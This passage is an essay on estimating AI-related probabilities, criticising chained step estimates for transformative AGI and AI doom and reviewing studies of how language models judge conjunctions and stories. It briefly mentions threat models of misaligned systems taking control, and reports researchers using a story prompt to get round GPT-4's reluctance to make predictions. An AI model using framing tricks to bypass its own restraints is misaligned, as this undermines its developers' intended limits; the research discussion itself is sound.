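In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. They define *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to be $25 an hour. Their estimate is about when this technology will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, but arguments about AI risk usually need an estimate like this for their first premise. They entered it in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

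| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
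| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any ten probabilities will have a low product. They defend theirs by saying that their steps are general, without assuming a particular kind of AI, and that they conditioned on earlier steps. Conditioning made them more optimistic about chip factories, since a world with working AGI would build many more. It also made them more pessimistic about regulation and war, since governments would have much more reason to step in and rival powers would have more reason to attack.

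Their case for the software steps depended heavily on the state of AI in 2023. They pointed out that years of investment had not produced AI that could replace drivers or radiologists, and that neural networks still struggled to make robots walk. They concluded that something fundamental was missing. AI driving has since become a commercial service in several American cities, which they had said would not surprise them. An expert they quote blames part of the delay in radiology on medical regulation and on hospitals that restrict access to their data. If obstacles like these lower the estimate for algorithms, and a separate step includes a 30% chance that regulation prevents AGI, the calculation may count the same obstacle twice.

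AI has improved at mathematics and programming much faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
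| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's review suggests that 60% and 40% were low for the first two steps, at least for work done on a computer. It doesn't show that multiplying steps causes underestimates, because people can also underestimate progress when they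 guess directly.

The revenue figure also bears on the third step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AI system using as much computation as a human brain would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023. At that price, $100 billion would buy 100,000 hours of work, or about what 50 full-time employees do in a year. Customers are clearly getting much more than that for their money. Today's systems can't do everything a person can, so this evidence is indirect, but a lot of valuable mental work seems to need far less computation than the estimate for a human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for that possibility by giving equal weight to ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to more than a hundred thousand times as much, but the upper ranges now look hard to defend.

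If a reader raises the first three steps to 95%, 80% and 80%, the total rises from 0.4% to 6.3%. Raising those three further could bring it only to about 10%, the product of the other seven steps. Some of those seven should probably change too. For example, a war that delays transformative AGI by five years would push it past 2043 if it was due in 2040, but not if it was due in 2030. Todd's results are little help in estimating the step about robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that doing a tenth of the world's work might take around 40 million new robots a year. Anyone who thinks that AI can transform the economy without robots should set that step to 100%, as they suggest.

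### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% probability. Multiplied together, these come to about 1.6%. Yudkowsky looked back at this forecast in 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's probabilities implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

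Yudkowsky used the case to describe the multiple-stage fallacy, which has three parts:

- **The analyst doesn't condition fully.** Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 at every stage. A Trump who had already won a series of primaries would be a much stronger candidate. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition don't change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.
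- **The analyst ignores other routes.** If an outcome can happen without one of the stages, the product is too low. Yudkowsky doesn't think this played much part in Silver's forecast.
- **The analyst gives every stage a middling number.** Suppose an event with a true probability of 90% has twenty stages. On average, each must have a probability of about 99.5%. Someone who thinks that sounds arrogant and says 95% will end up with 36%.

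The last mistake is easy to confuse with caution. An analyst who is underconfident about each of six stages, and so gives each one 50%, ends up overconfident about the conclusion, because multiplying the stages implies being more than 98% sure that the event won't happen.

One nomination can't prove that Silver's 2% was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low number may have been sensible at the time. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it shows how much too low Silver's numbers for the later stages were, given that the earlier stages had happened. Correcting only the last two stages would have raised the forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. For a much higher forecast, Silver would also have needed higher numbers for the early stages.

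### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's worst example of the multiple-stage fallacy was a blog post by Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said that each of his estimates assumed the earlier stages had succeeded, as he had noted in a footnote, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely than the main one. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the overall probability had passed a threshold he had set in advance.

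Kaufman concedes that conditioning on a long series of successes is difficult. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained that if everything went well for decades, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later stages more likely. It is hard to carry a change like that through dozens of estimates. Kaufman also admits that the first version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version after someone else pointed it out.

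He also points out that businesses often use this method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure. But those businesses have measured what share of the people who reached each page went on to the next, so their numbers are conditional from the start. No such data exist for civilisations building superintelligence. The experience of good forecasters is closer to the AI case. According to a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

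The chain rule itself is not in dispute, and Carlsmith adds that avoiding it has risks too. A direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go right or wrong, and some outcomes do need many conditions. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted, the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can therefore wrongly suggest that the mistake is listing stages at all, rather than how people fill in the list.

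### Harms's answer to the 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy when he wrote his review. He said he had conditioned on the failure of the earlier escapes, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who gets through three stages will very likely get through the rest, while even badly misaligned AI doesn't guarantee that everyone dies.

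Harms replies that saying "I am conditioning" is not enough, and that the review makes all three mistakes. He objects most to a passage about taking "the outside view on each step", or judging each step by general experience rather than by its details. To show how this can mislead, he builds a chain of steps that makes doom look likely instead. For humanity to survive superintelligence for a century, it must survive 2026, then 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone with no particular knowledge of 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving that year reasonable. But a 99% chance for each of a hundred years gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of doom.

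A simple model shows how conditioning would change this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 10% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of surviving the first year is 99%, as in Harms's example, but every year that people survive is evidence that superintelligence is harmless. By 2093 the yearly risk would be about one in 100,000, and the total risk over the century would be 10% rather than 63%.

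The same reasoning applies to the five escapes, where it makes the outcome more likely. Better safety methods matter only if ordinary training has failed, and in that case the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected. He still gives them a 70% chance, the same as ordinary training. He may have lowered this from a higher number, but the review would be more convincing if he had said so. Lowering the third escape to 50% and the fourth to 40% would raise the risk from 2.6% to 6.5%.

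Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. One power-hungry system might take control even if most are safe, people might gradually lose influence as AI systems outcompete them, or someone might use an obedient AI system to do terrible harm. The blogger separately gave this last danger 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment, so quoting only the misalignment figure leaves out most of the risk he sees.

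### When lists of routes exaggerate

People who think a risk estimate is too low often answer that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any of several routes could lead to it. They can be right, since many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome. But listing routes can also push an estimate too high, just as listing stages can push it too low. Few people want to assign a probability as low as one in a thousand to a danger they have just imagined. If twenty mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 0.3%, the total is 6%, but an analyst who gives each a cautious-looking 3% gets 60%. Hill's search planners did something similar with the exits from their search area.

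Writers on AI risk rarely publish a sum of the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe. More often they say only that the case is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, which makes mistakes in adding harder to catch than mistakes in multiplying. Routes can also depend on the same condition. If every takeover story requires AI systems with unintended goals, and the chance of such systems is 20%, then ten or twenty such stories together can't be more than 20% likely.

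The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four stories in which humanity survives: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, people ban further development, powerful AI systems turn out to share human values, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. This argument has the same structure as the five escapes, and it can give almost any answer depending on the probabilities chosen. The risk is 6% if each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and 66% if each has a 90% chance.

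Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, objected that they might have missed some ways to survive, so their result is only an upper limit on the risk. For example, if there are many superhuman AI systems, the well-behaved ones might keep the others in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree with Dung in principle, but doubt that their estimate is much too high. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep him away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. If he doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list.

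The comparison seems too optimistic. People know why friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a world with superintelligence. Also, an estimate built on survival stories is an upper limit on the risk only if each story ends in survival. Even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, an owner could order a massacre. Carlsmith's product has the opposite bias and is a lower limit on the risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false.

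### Uncertainty about the steps

All these calculations use one number for each step, but people are seldom sure of their numbers. Someone who says 50% may mean that the step is either very likely or very unlikely, but they can't tell which.

An argument might have six steps, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, both equally likely. Each step averages 50%, so the product is 1.6%. If the steps are unrelated, 1.6% is the right answer, but it is an average of very different cases. In the median case, three steps are at 90% and three at 10%, and the outcome has a probability of only 0.07%. In one case out of 64, all six steps are at 90% and the outcome has a probability of 53%. That case accounts for more than half of the 1.6%.

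The outcome is much more likely if the steps have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the six steps has a 90% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each step by itself is still at 50%, but the probability of all six is about 27%. An analyst who conditions correctly gets the same answer, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. The conditional probabilities are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest. An analyst who uses 50% for every step commits the first part of Yudkowsky's fallacy and gets 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of 17.

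One entrant in an essay contest applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's model and started a dispute about averages. He asked 42 people for the probability of each step, then mixed their answers to produce a large set of possible forecasts. Most were low, but a few were very high. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds and got 1.6%, while their ordinary average was 9.65%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To take the geometric mean of the odds from several forecasts, an analyst multiplies them together, takes the root (the square root for two forecasts, the cube root for three) and turns the result back into a probability. This is a reasonable way to combine the opinions of equally good forecasters, but critics of the essay argued that it is the wrong way to handle one person's uncertainty about which world they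 live in. Suppose an unseen coin toss has already decided whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance of happening. By the law of total probability, its chance is 25%, the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who used the 9% would turn down a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't, which earns $5 on average.

The critics seem right for the purpose of deciding what to do about a risk, because the few dangerous worlds in the entrant's model count in full towards the probability of a catastrophe. The entrant replied that his main point was the spread, and he was right that most of the possible worlds in his model were much safer than the average one. Mixing different people's answers may also have made the result too low, because someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. Carlsmith noticed that sampling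 from ranges for his own premises similarly missed some of the correlations between them.

### Finding the error

A low product may be correct, and so may a high total. A reader who suspects either can test the numbers in several ways:

- **Imagine the news.** Write a short report in which the earlier steps have just happened, and then estimate the next one again. If an analyst's number is the same with and without the report, they probably haven't conditioned. The right number may be higher, as with Trump's later stages, or lower, as with war in a world that has AGI.
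- **Merge or split steps.** Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises have a product of 26%. Someone who hasn't seen his numbers could estimate the two as a single step. An answer of 50% would mean either that his separate numbers are too low or that the merged question hides how much has to happen. Asking what could go wrong at each point would help to decide which.
- **Make each step false.** If the outcome could still happen, the product is too low, and the law of total probability gives the missing amount.
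- **Write the opposite argument.** Estimate the chance of survival with as many steps as the chance of doom. The two answers should add up to 100%, and if they don't, at least one set of numbers is wrong.
- **Look for a shared condition.** A list of routes that all need the same thing can't be more likely than that thing. Routes that overlap can't simply be added.
- **Return when some steps are settled.** The numbers for the remaining steps should still look right. For Silver's last two stages they didn't. The last seven steps in the 0.4% estimate imply that even with cheap, fast-learning AGI software, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is only about 10%. Anyone who finds that too low now has to argue about robots, factories, regulation and war, because faster progress in software isn't enough to change it.

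## How language models judge conjunctions and respond to stories

A language model can invent a scenario, split it into steps and assign a probability to each. It learned to write from human text, which contains many persuasive stories and many explanations of the conjunction fallacy. Researchers could not have known in advance which would affect its probabilities more, so they have been testing models, mostly with the Linda problem.

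### Linda as a test for machines

The first tests were informal. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes giving ChatGPT the Linda problem with her name changed to Marta and her age changed from 31 to 33. ChatGPT recognized the problem and explained the original correctly. The paper leaves open whether ChatGPT reasoned its way to the answer or imitated people who already knew it.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tried to separate these possibilities. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each problem came in two versions that differed only in wording that didn't affect the right answer. For each model, they compared the number of problems it solved only in the first version with the number it solved only in the second.

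In one test of 500 problems, the prompt began with a solved example. All the models did worse when the person in the example was "Bob" than when she was "Linda", although the logic was the same. In another test, of 400 problems, the added detail either fitted the person or didn't. For Kai, a community leader who cares about preserving his cultural heritage, models were more likely to rate "law enforcement worker" plus a detail as more probable than "law enforcement worker" alone when the detail was "participates in cultural preservation organizations" than when it was "learns to play the ukulele". A third set included forecasts about celebrities. One compared the chance that Taylor Swift's first show on a future tour would be a flop with the chance that it would be a flop and she would then go on to sell over a million tickets. Models did better when an unknown "Lauren" replaced her.

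Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on surface patterns rather than reasoning. The result with Bob supports this, because a name in an example can't change the logic of the next problem. The other two results are weaker support, because people also make the error more often when the added detail fits, as the violinist experiment showed, yet they can reason about probability in other settings. *Meaningless is better* (2024) found that models did better when meaningless labels replaced the suggestive words in such problems, which is compatible with both readings.

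A model that has learned to expect trick questions can also mistake a straightforward question for one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the description to state that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. Neither answer is a conjunction, and the description already states the second. The paper gives the response of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example of what it calls "reasoning delirium".

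### Five hundred right and five hundred wrong

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found the sharpest contrast so far in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, where they tested Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built to make fast decisions for other software. Jev receives a question with a list of options and, instead of writing text, returns the probability that each option is the right choice.

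Between 30 September and 5 October 2026, Jev answered the original conjunction problem 500 times, with the options in each order half the time, and was correct every time. It also answered an edited version 500 times. The options were again that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose wrongly every time and gave the wrong answer an average probability of more than 97%. Software that used Jev's confidence to decide which answers a human should check would not have flagged these errors.

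Jev may have learned the answer to the famous problem and not the rule behind it. Imperatrice and colleagues say their results suggest this but don't establish it. The comparison rests on only two problems, and 500 answers to the same question show only how stable Jev's answer to it is. The edited version may also have been harder for some reason other than its unfamiliarity. In the same study, Jev solved three adapted puzzles of another kind, each with a tempting wrong answer, in all 500 attempts, so editing a famous problem didn't always make it fail.

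A follow-up with 30 new conjunction problems is therefore better evidence. The problems varied in subject, wording, language and the plausibility of the added event, and Jev answered each one 500 times. It was wrong 54% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But its answers weren't random, because it got eleven problems right every time and nine wrong every time. Its accuracy averaged 52% when the single event was listed first and 40% when the conjunction was. For two problems, reversing the order raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

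These results show that Jev doesn't apply the conjunction rule reliably. Testing whether memory explains its success with the Linda problem would require many versions that differ from the original by increasing amounts, with an added detail that fits equally well in each. If accuracy fell as the wording got further from the original, memory would probably explain the success.

The same doubt applies to older results that looked encouraging. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs and tested for mistakes such as ignoring base rates or expecting a run of luck to end. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, its predecessor to two, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each. On the other six questions, which were about preferences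 such as attitudes to gains and losses, the larger and newer models tended to answer more like people.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power helped the larger models find the statistically right answers to the belief questions. The larger models may also have seen more copies of these questions with their solutions in training, since the prompts used the psychologists' original wording. This objection applies less to another of their tests, in which models saw charts of a random series and forecast its next values. The larger models were again closer to the truth than the smaller ones, so some of the improvement was probably real, although this test did not involve conjunctions.

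### Asking for one probability at a time

People rarely ask a forecaster to choose between two statements. They usually ask a model how likely something is and get a single number. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026) tested models this way, sending each question as a separate message. The model replied with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasons.

Their main test used 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar. Each model gave the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student doesn't. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was above 100% for 14 of the 16 models, reaching 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash and 110% for GPT-5.4. The exceptions were Claude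 Opus 4.6, at 94.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 92.3%. When a scenario stated the odds, every model repeated them.

People can do better at this task. The Toronto medical students' two averages added up to 99%. Support theory, which predicts a total of 100% in such cases, doesn't describe these models well.

Cho and Koshiyama call the surplus above 100 the *skew* and treat a positive skew as optimism. That label suits some models better than others. GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of 57% to the good outcomes and 56% to the bad ones, so it overstated the probability of whichever outcome it was asked about. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths had already reported incoherent probabilities for events and their opposites in work first released in 2024, but they measured only the size of the mismatch, not its direction. The direction seems to depend on how a company trains a raw text predictor to be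 an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this training and found that the skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models.

They also tested five models on the conjunction rule and on the rule that the probability of something should keep moving in one direction as the evidence for it gets steadily stronger or weaker.

| Model | Broke the conjunction rule | Moved the wrong way as the evidence changed |
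|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

The table gives the results in English. Three of the models also took the tests in nine other languages. Their average rate of conjunction errors ranged from 0.5% for Sonnet to 8.5% for Haiku, while the rate for the second rule was between 26% and 47% in every language.

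The low rates of conjunction errors are encouraging, and more impressive than a right answer to the Linda problem, because the models, like the forecasters in Istanbul, didn't see the two statements side by side and so had no cue to compare them. But the test was small, with ten sets of conjunction questions per language. The English rates are all multiples of 5%, so Mistral Large's 10% may be as few as two failures out of twenty.

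A model can also pass this test and still misjudge how likely a long story is. It could give the five-step story 60% when its own probabilities for the steps multiply to 33%. Neither the Linda problem nor Cho and Koshiyama's conjunction test can detect this product error, because both test only for the conjunction fallacy, the crudest of the three errors. The models in these tests were also judging short statements that someone else had written. A model that writes its own scenario chooses steps that seem natural to it, which might make the whole scenario seem more likely than one written by someone else.

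### When the evidence gets stronger

The results for the second rule are more worrying for anyone who wants conditional probabilities from a model. Each test had four questions, with evidence that grew steadily stronger or weaker. In an invented example, a startup has one paying customer in the first question, then five, twenty and a hundred in the next three. The model's estimate of its chance of survival should not fall from one question to the next. Random estimates would move the wrong way in about half of the steps, so a failure rate of around 30% is better than chance but not very good.

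The rate doesn't show how large the failures were. An answer of 62% followed by 61% is a much smaller mistake than 62% followed by 40%. The models' settings also added some randomness to their answers, which could produce small reversals where two steps should have nearly the same probability. Cho and Koshiyama think that training corrects single-step rules more easily than consistent reasoning over a series of steps. Another possible explanation is that the conjunction rule is famous and appears in many textbooks with worked answers, while there is no famous example for consistency over a series of steps.

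Updating in the wrong direction is separate from the three errors, but it could also cause a bad estimate of a chain, even if the model multiplied perfectly. Each step that happens in a scenario is evidence about the next one, so a model that sometimes lowers its probability when the evidence improves will sometimes multiply by the wrong number.

### One sentence of good or bad news

Cho and Koshiyama also tested how adding a single favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario changed the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. A favourable sentence for the exam scenario was that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. The unfavourable sentence for a startup running low on money was that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. Favourable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and unfavourable ones lowered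 them by 7 to 10. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions of the same scenario was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet.

These sentences contain information that a forecaster would be wrong to ignore, so the shift in the model's estimate doesn't by itself prove that one line of narrative can sway a model unduly. That depends on how far the sentences should have moved the estimate.

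Bayes' rule gives a way to check whether these changes are justified. For a rise from 50% to 64% to be correct, the added sentence must be about 1.8 times as likely to be true of students who pass as of students who fail. If 70% of those who pass and 40% of those who fail have answered several practice questions correctly beforehand, the ratio is 1.75 and nearly the whole rise is justified. If the figures are 70% and 60%, because most students who have reviewed the material can do a few practice questions, the estimate should rise only to about 54%. Neither pair of figures is absurd. An 8-point fall from 50% requires a ratio of only about 1.4 in the other direction, which seems modest for a company whose costs are growing almost as fast as its income.

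So the experiment can't show whether any of the shift was excessive, or by how much. The larger effect of good news doesn't show a bias either, because nobody matched the good and bad sentences for strength. To measure the story error, an experimenter could add a sentence that vividly restates what the scenario already implies, such as a description of the student at a desk with the class notes open. Any shift that followed would be an error, because the sentence adds no information. Alternatively, the experimenter could ask the model separately how common such a sentence would be among students who pass and among students who fail, then compare the model's actual shift with the one that Bayes' rule gives for those estimates.

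Jev's results hint at what the first kind of test might find. In a shoplifting case that included an irrelevant remark about the sum of two dice, Jev recommended a sentence about half a month longer when the sum was 12 than when it was 2. The difference was about two and a half months in the human experiment that inspired this one. Jev's probabilities could also change a lot while its choices stayed the same. In one problem, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains added 34 points to the probability of the risky option, but Jev chose that option only 3% of the time, so a test that recorded only choices would have missed almost all of the change.

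### Forecasting by writing a story

Some economists have suggested that stories make models better forecasters. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the March 2022 Academy Awards in two ways. They ran the experiment in mid-2023, when both models' training data ended in September 2021. The direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter announce the winner on television. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner.

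| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference arose because GPT-4 often didn't name a single winner when asked directly. For best actor, it declined to predict almost half the time and named several people in another 26% of trials. Of the 26 direct answers that named one person, 19 (73%) named Will Smith. For best actress, the same adjustment raises Chastain from 13% to about 22%. The story still did better in both cases, but by much less than in the table. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT reluctant to predict and that fiction got around this. If so, the story may have made GPT-4 more willing to answer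 without making its predictions more accurate.

Five awards from one evening are also a small sample. Some later text could have reached GPT-4, although it failed to name the winners of a basketball tournament or a lottery from the same period. An answer that comes up 100 times out of 100 also isn't a good probability, because nobody could reasonably have been certain in September 2021 that Kotsur would win.

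In their attempt to forecast inflation, the story's details affected GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 did badly when the story showed an unnamed economist lecturing to students. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, its monthly figures spread over a wide range that usually included the real ones. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true and relevant, made Powell's figures lower and less accurate.

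In July 2025, Lu tested the claim on a much larger scale in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. She gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended. She used a direct prompt and a narrative prompt, and supplied the same news summaries with both. In the direct prompt, she told the model to act as an expert forecaster, start from how often such events happen and list arguments on both sides. In the narrative prompt, she asked for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the event, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and say what probability their models had given it.

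Lu scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. She set aside 130 of the questions and collected the news for each on the day it opened, so that the news couldn't include later information.

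| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Separate set, direct | Separate set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The script made eleven of the twelve models less accurate on the main set and ten of them less accurate on the separate set. Qwen3-235B did slightly better with it on both. For o3, the best model on the main set, the drop in accuracy was much smaller on the separate set, and small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell a lot on both sets for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and with the script each did worse on at least one set than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

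This is strong evidence against the idea that fiction reliably brings out hidden forecasting ability. It is weaker evidence that storytelling itself does harm, because the two prompts differed in many ways. The script was short, and its prompt left out the advice about base rates and opposing arguments. The prompt also told the model that the two experts are never wrong, an instruction Lu added because some scripts otherwise had them sighing over a missed prediction. With the script, both Claude models were badly underconfident, giving around 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, though one might expect that instruction to produce extreme probabilities.

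Lu also reports that expert forecasters were far ahead of the models, with a score of 0.023 against 0.135 for o3. This comparison seems to mix a median with a mean. The experts' median score across 157 questions was 0.023, but their mean was 0.157. The figure for o3 appears to be a mean, so o3 may have done better than the experts on the main set. On the separate set, the experts' mean was 0.122, but they answered only 41 of the questions. All these models are now well over a year old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

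Neither experiment measured any of the three errors directly. Lu's comes closest to measuring the story error, since the same model with the same news gave different probabilities depending on whether it was writing fiction. It must have used the news poorly in at least one of the two cases. But her scripts described a single event in retrospect, and no model had to build a chain of steps leading to an event. In a closer test of scenario writing, researchers would ask a model for a probability, have it write a detailed path to the outcome without any new facts, and then ask for the probability again.

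### Stories that contradict themselves

A model that judges a whole scenario also has to notice when one of its steps doesn't follow. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 25 pairs of nearly identical short stories. In one version of each story, a later event contradicts something established earlier, as when Mary, a committed vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and their weights were public, so the researchers could see the probabilities the models assigned to each word.

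The models gave the same sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story than when it fit. A simple classifier could tell the two versions apart from the models' internal activity at that sentence, with about 80% accuracy. But when asked to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, most models rated the two versions nearly alike. Qwen2.5 7B gave the consistent stories 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with ratings of 6.47 and 4.61. Two small reasoning models didn't solve the problem of similar ratings, although one rated the versions more than a point apart.

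Coherence here means that a story fits together, not that probabilities obey the rules. The result still matters for scenarios because, by the chain rule, a step with a very low conditional probability, such as the cheeseburger, should lower the probability of any story that contains it. The models detected the unlikely step while processing the story, but their ratings of the whole story mostly didn't reflect it. This resembles the product error, though a coherence rating is not a probability, and larger models may well do better. de Langis and colleagues also found that the models were better at detecting events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than behaviour that clashes with a character. Human readers show no such difference. This matters for scenarios about governments or AI companies, which often depend on whether the characters would act as described.

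### People who read a model's reasons

A model's story can also mislead its readers, even if the model's own probability is sound. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment with 320 people. Each participant made 20 decisions, either all about whether a secondary-school student would pass a class or all about whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts, such as the student's age, study time and number of absences.

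A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive ones produced no further increase, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive writing would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but the results supported neither prediction.

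A later analysis suggests why following the AI more often didn't help. GPT-4o was right about two thirds to three quarters of the time, and people who saw only its prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it. Adding an explanation increased how often people followed its wrong predictions at least as much as it increased how often they followed its right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

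This experiment comes closest of all these to measuring the story error in people. The explanations drew on facts participants could already see in the table, so they added little evidence beyond GPT-4o's view of which facts mattered. People still gave the prediction more weight. But participants made yes-or-no decisions and didn't state probabilities, so the size of any change in belief is unknown. The explanations were also brief and justified a single prediction, without describing a chain of future events. Participants learned within seconds whether the AI was right, while someone who reads a model's scenario about 2030 may wait years.

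## Testing whether a model's stated probability fits its own chain

To detect the product error, we need the same model's probability for each step of a chain and for the whole chain. Researchers have published several ways to check whether a model's forecasts agree with one another, and one covers chains of three events. Nobody seems to have tried this on a scenario the model wrote itself, but the published tests include most of what is needed.

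### Betting against a forecaster

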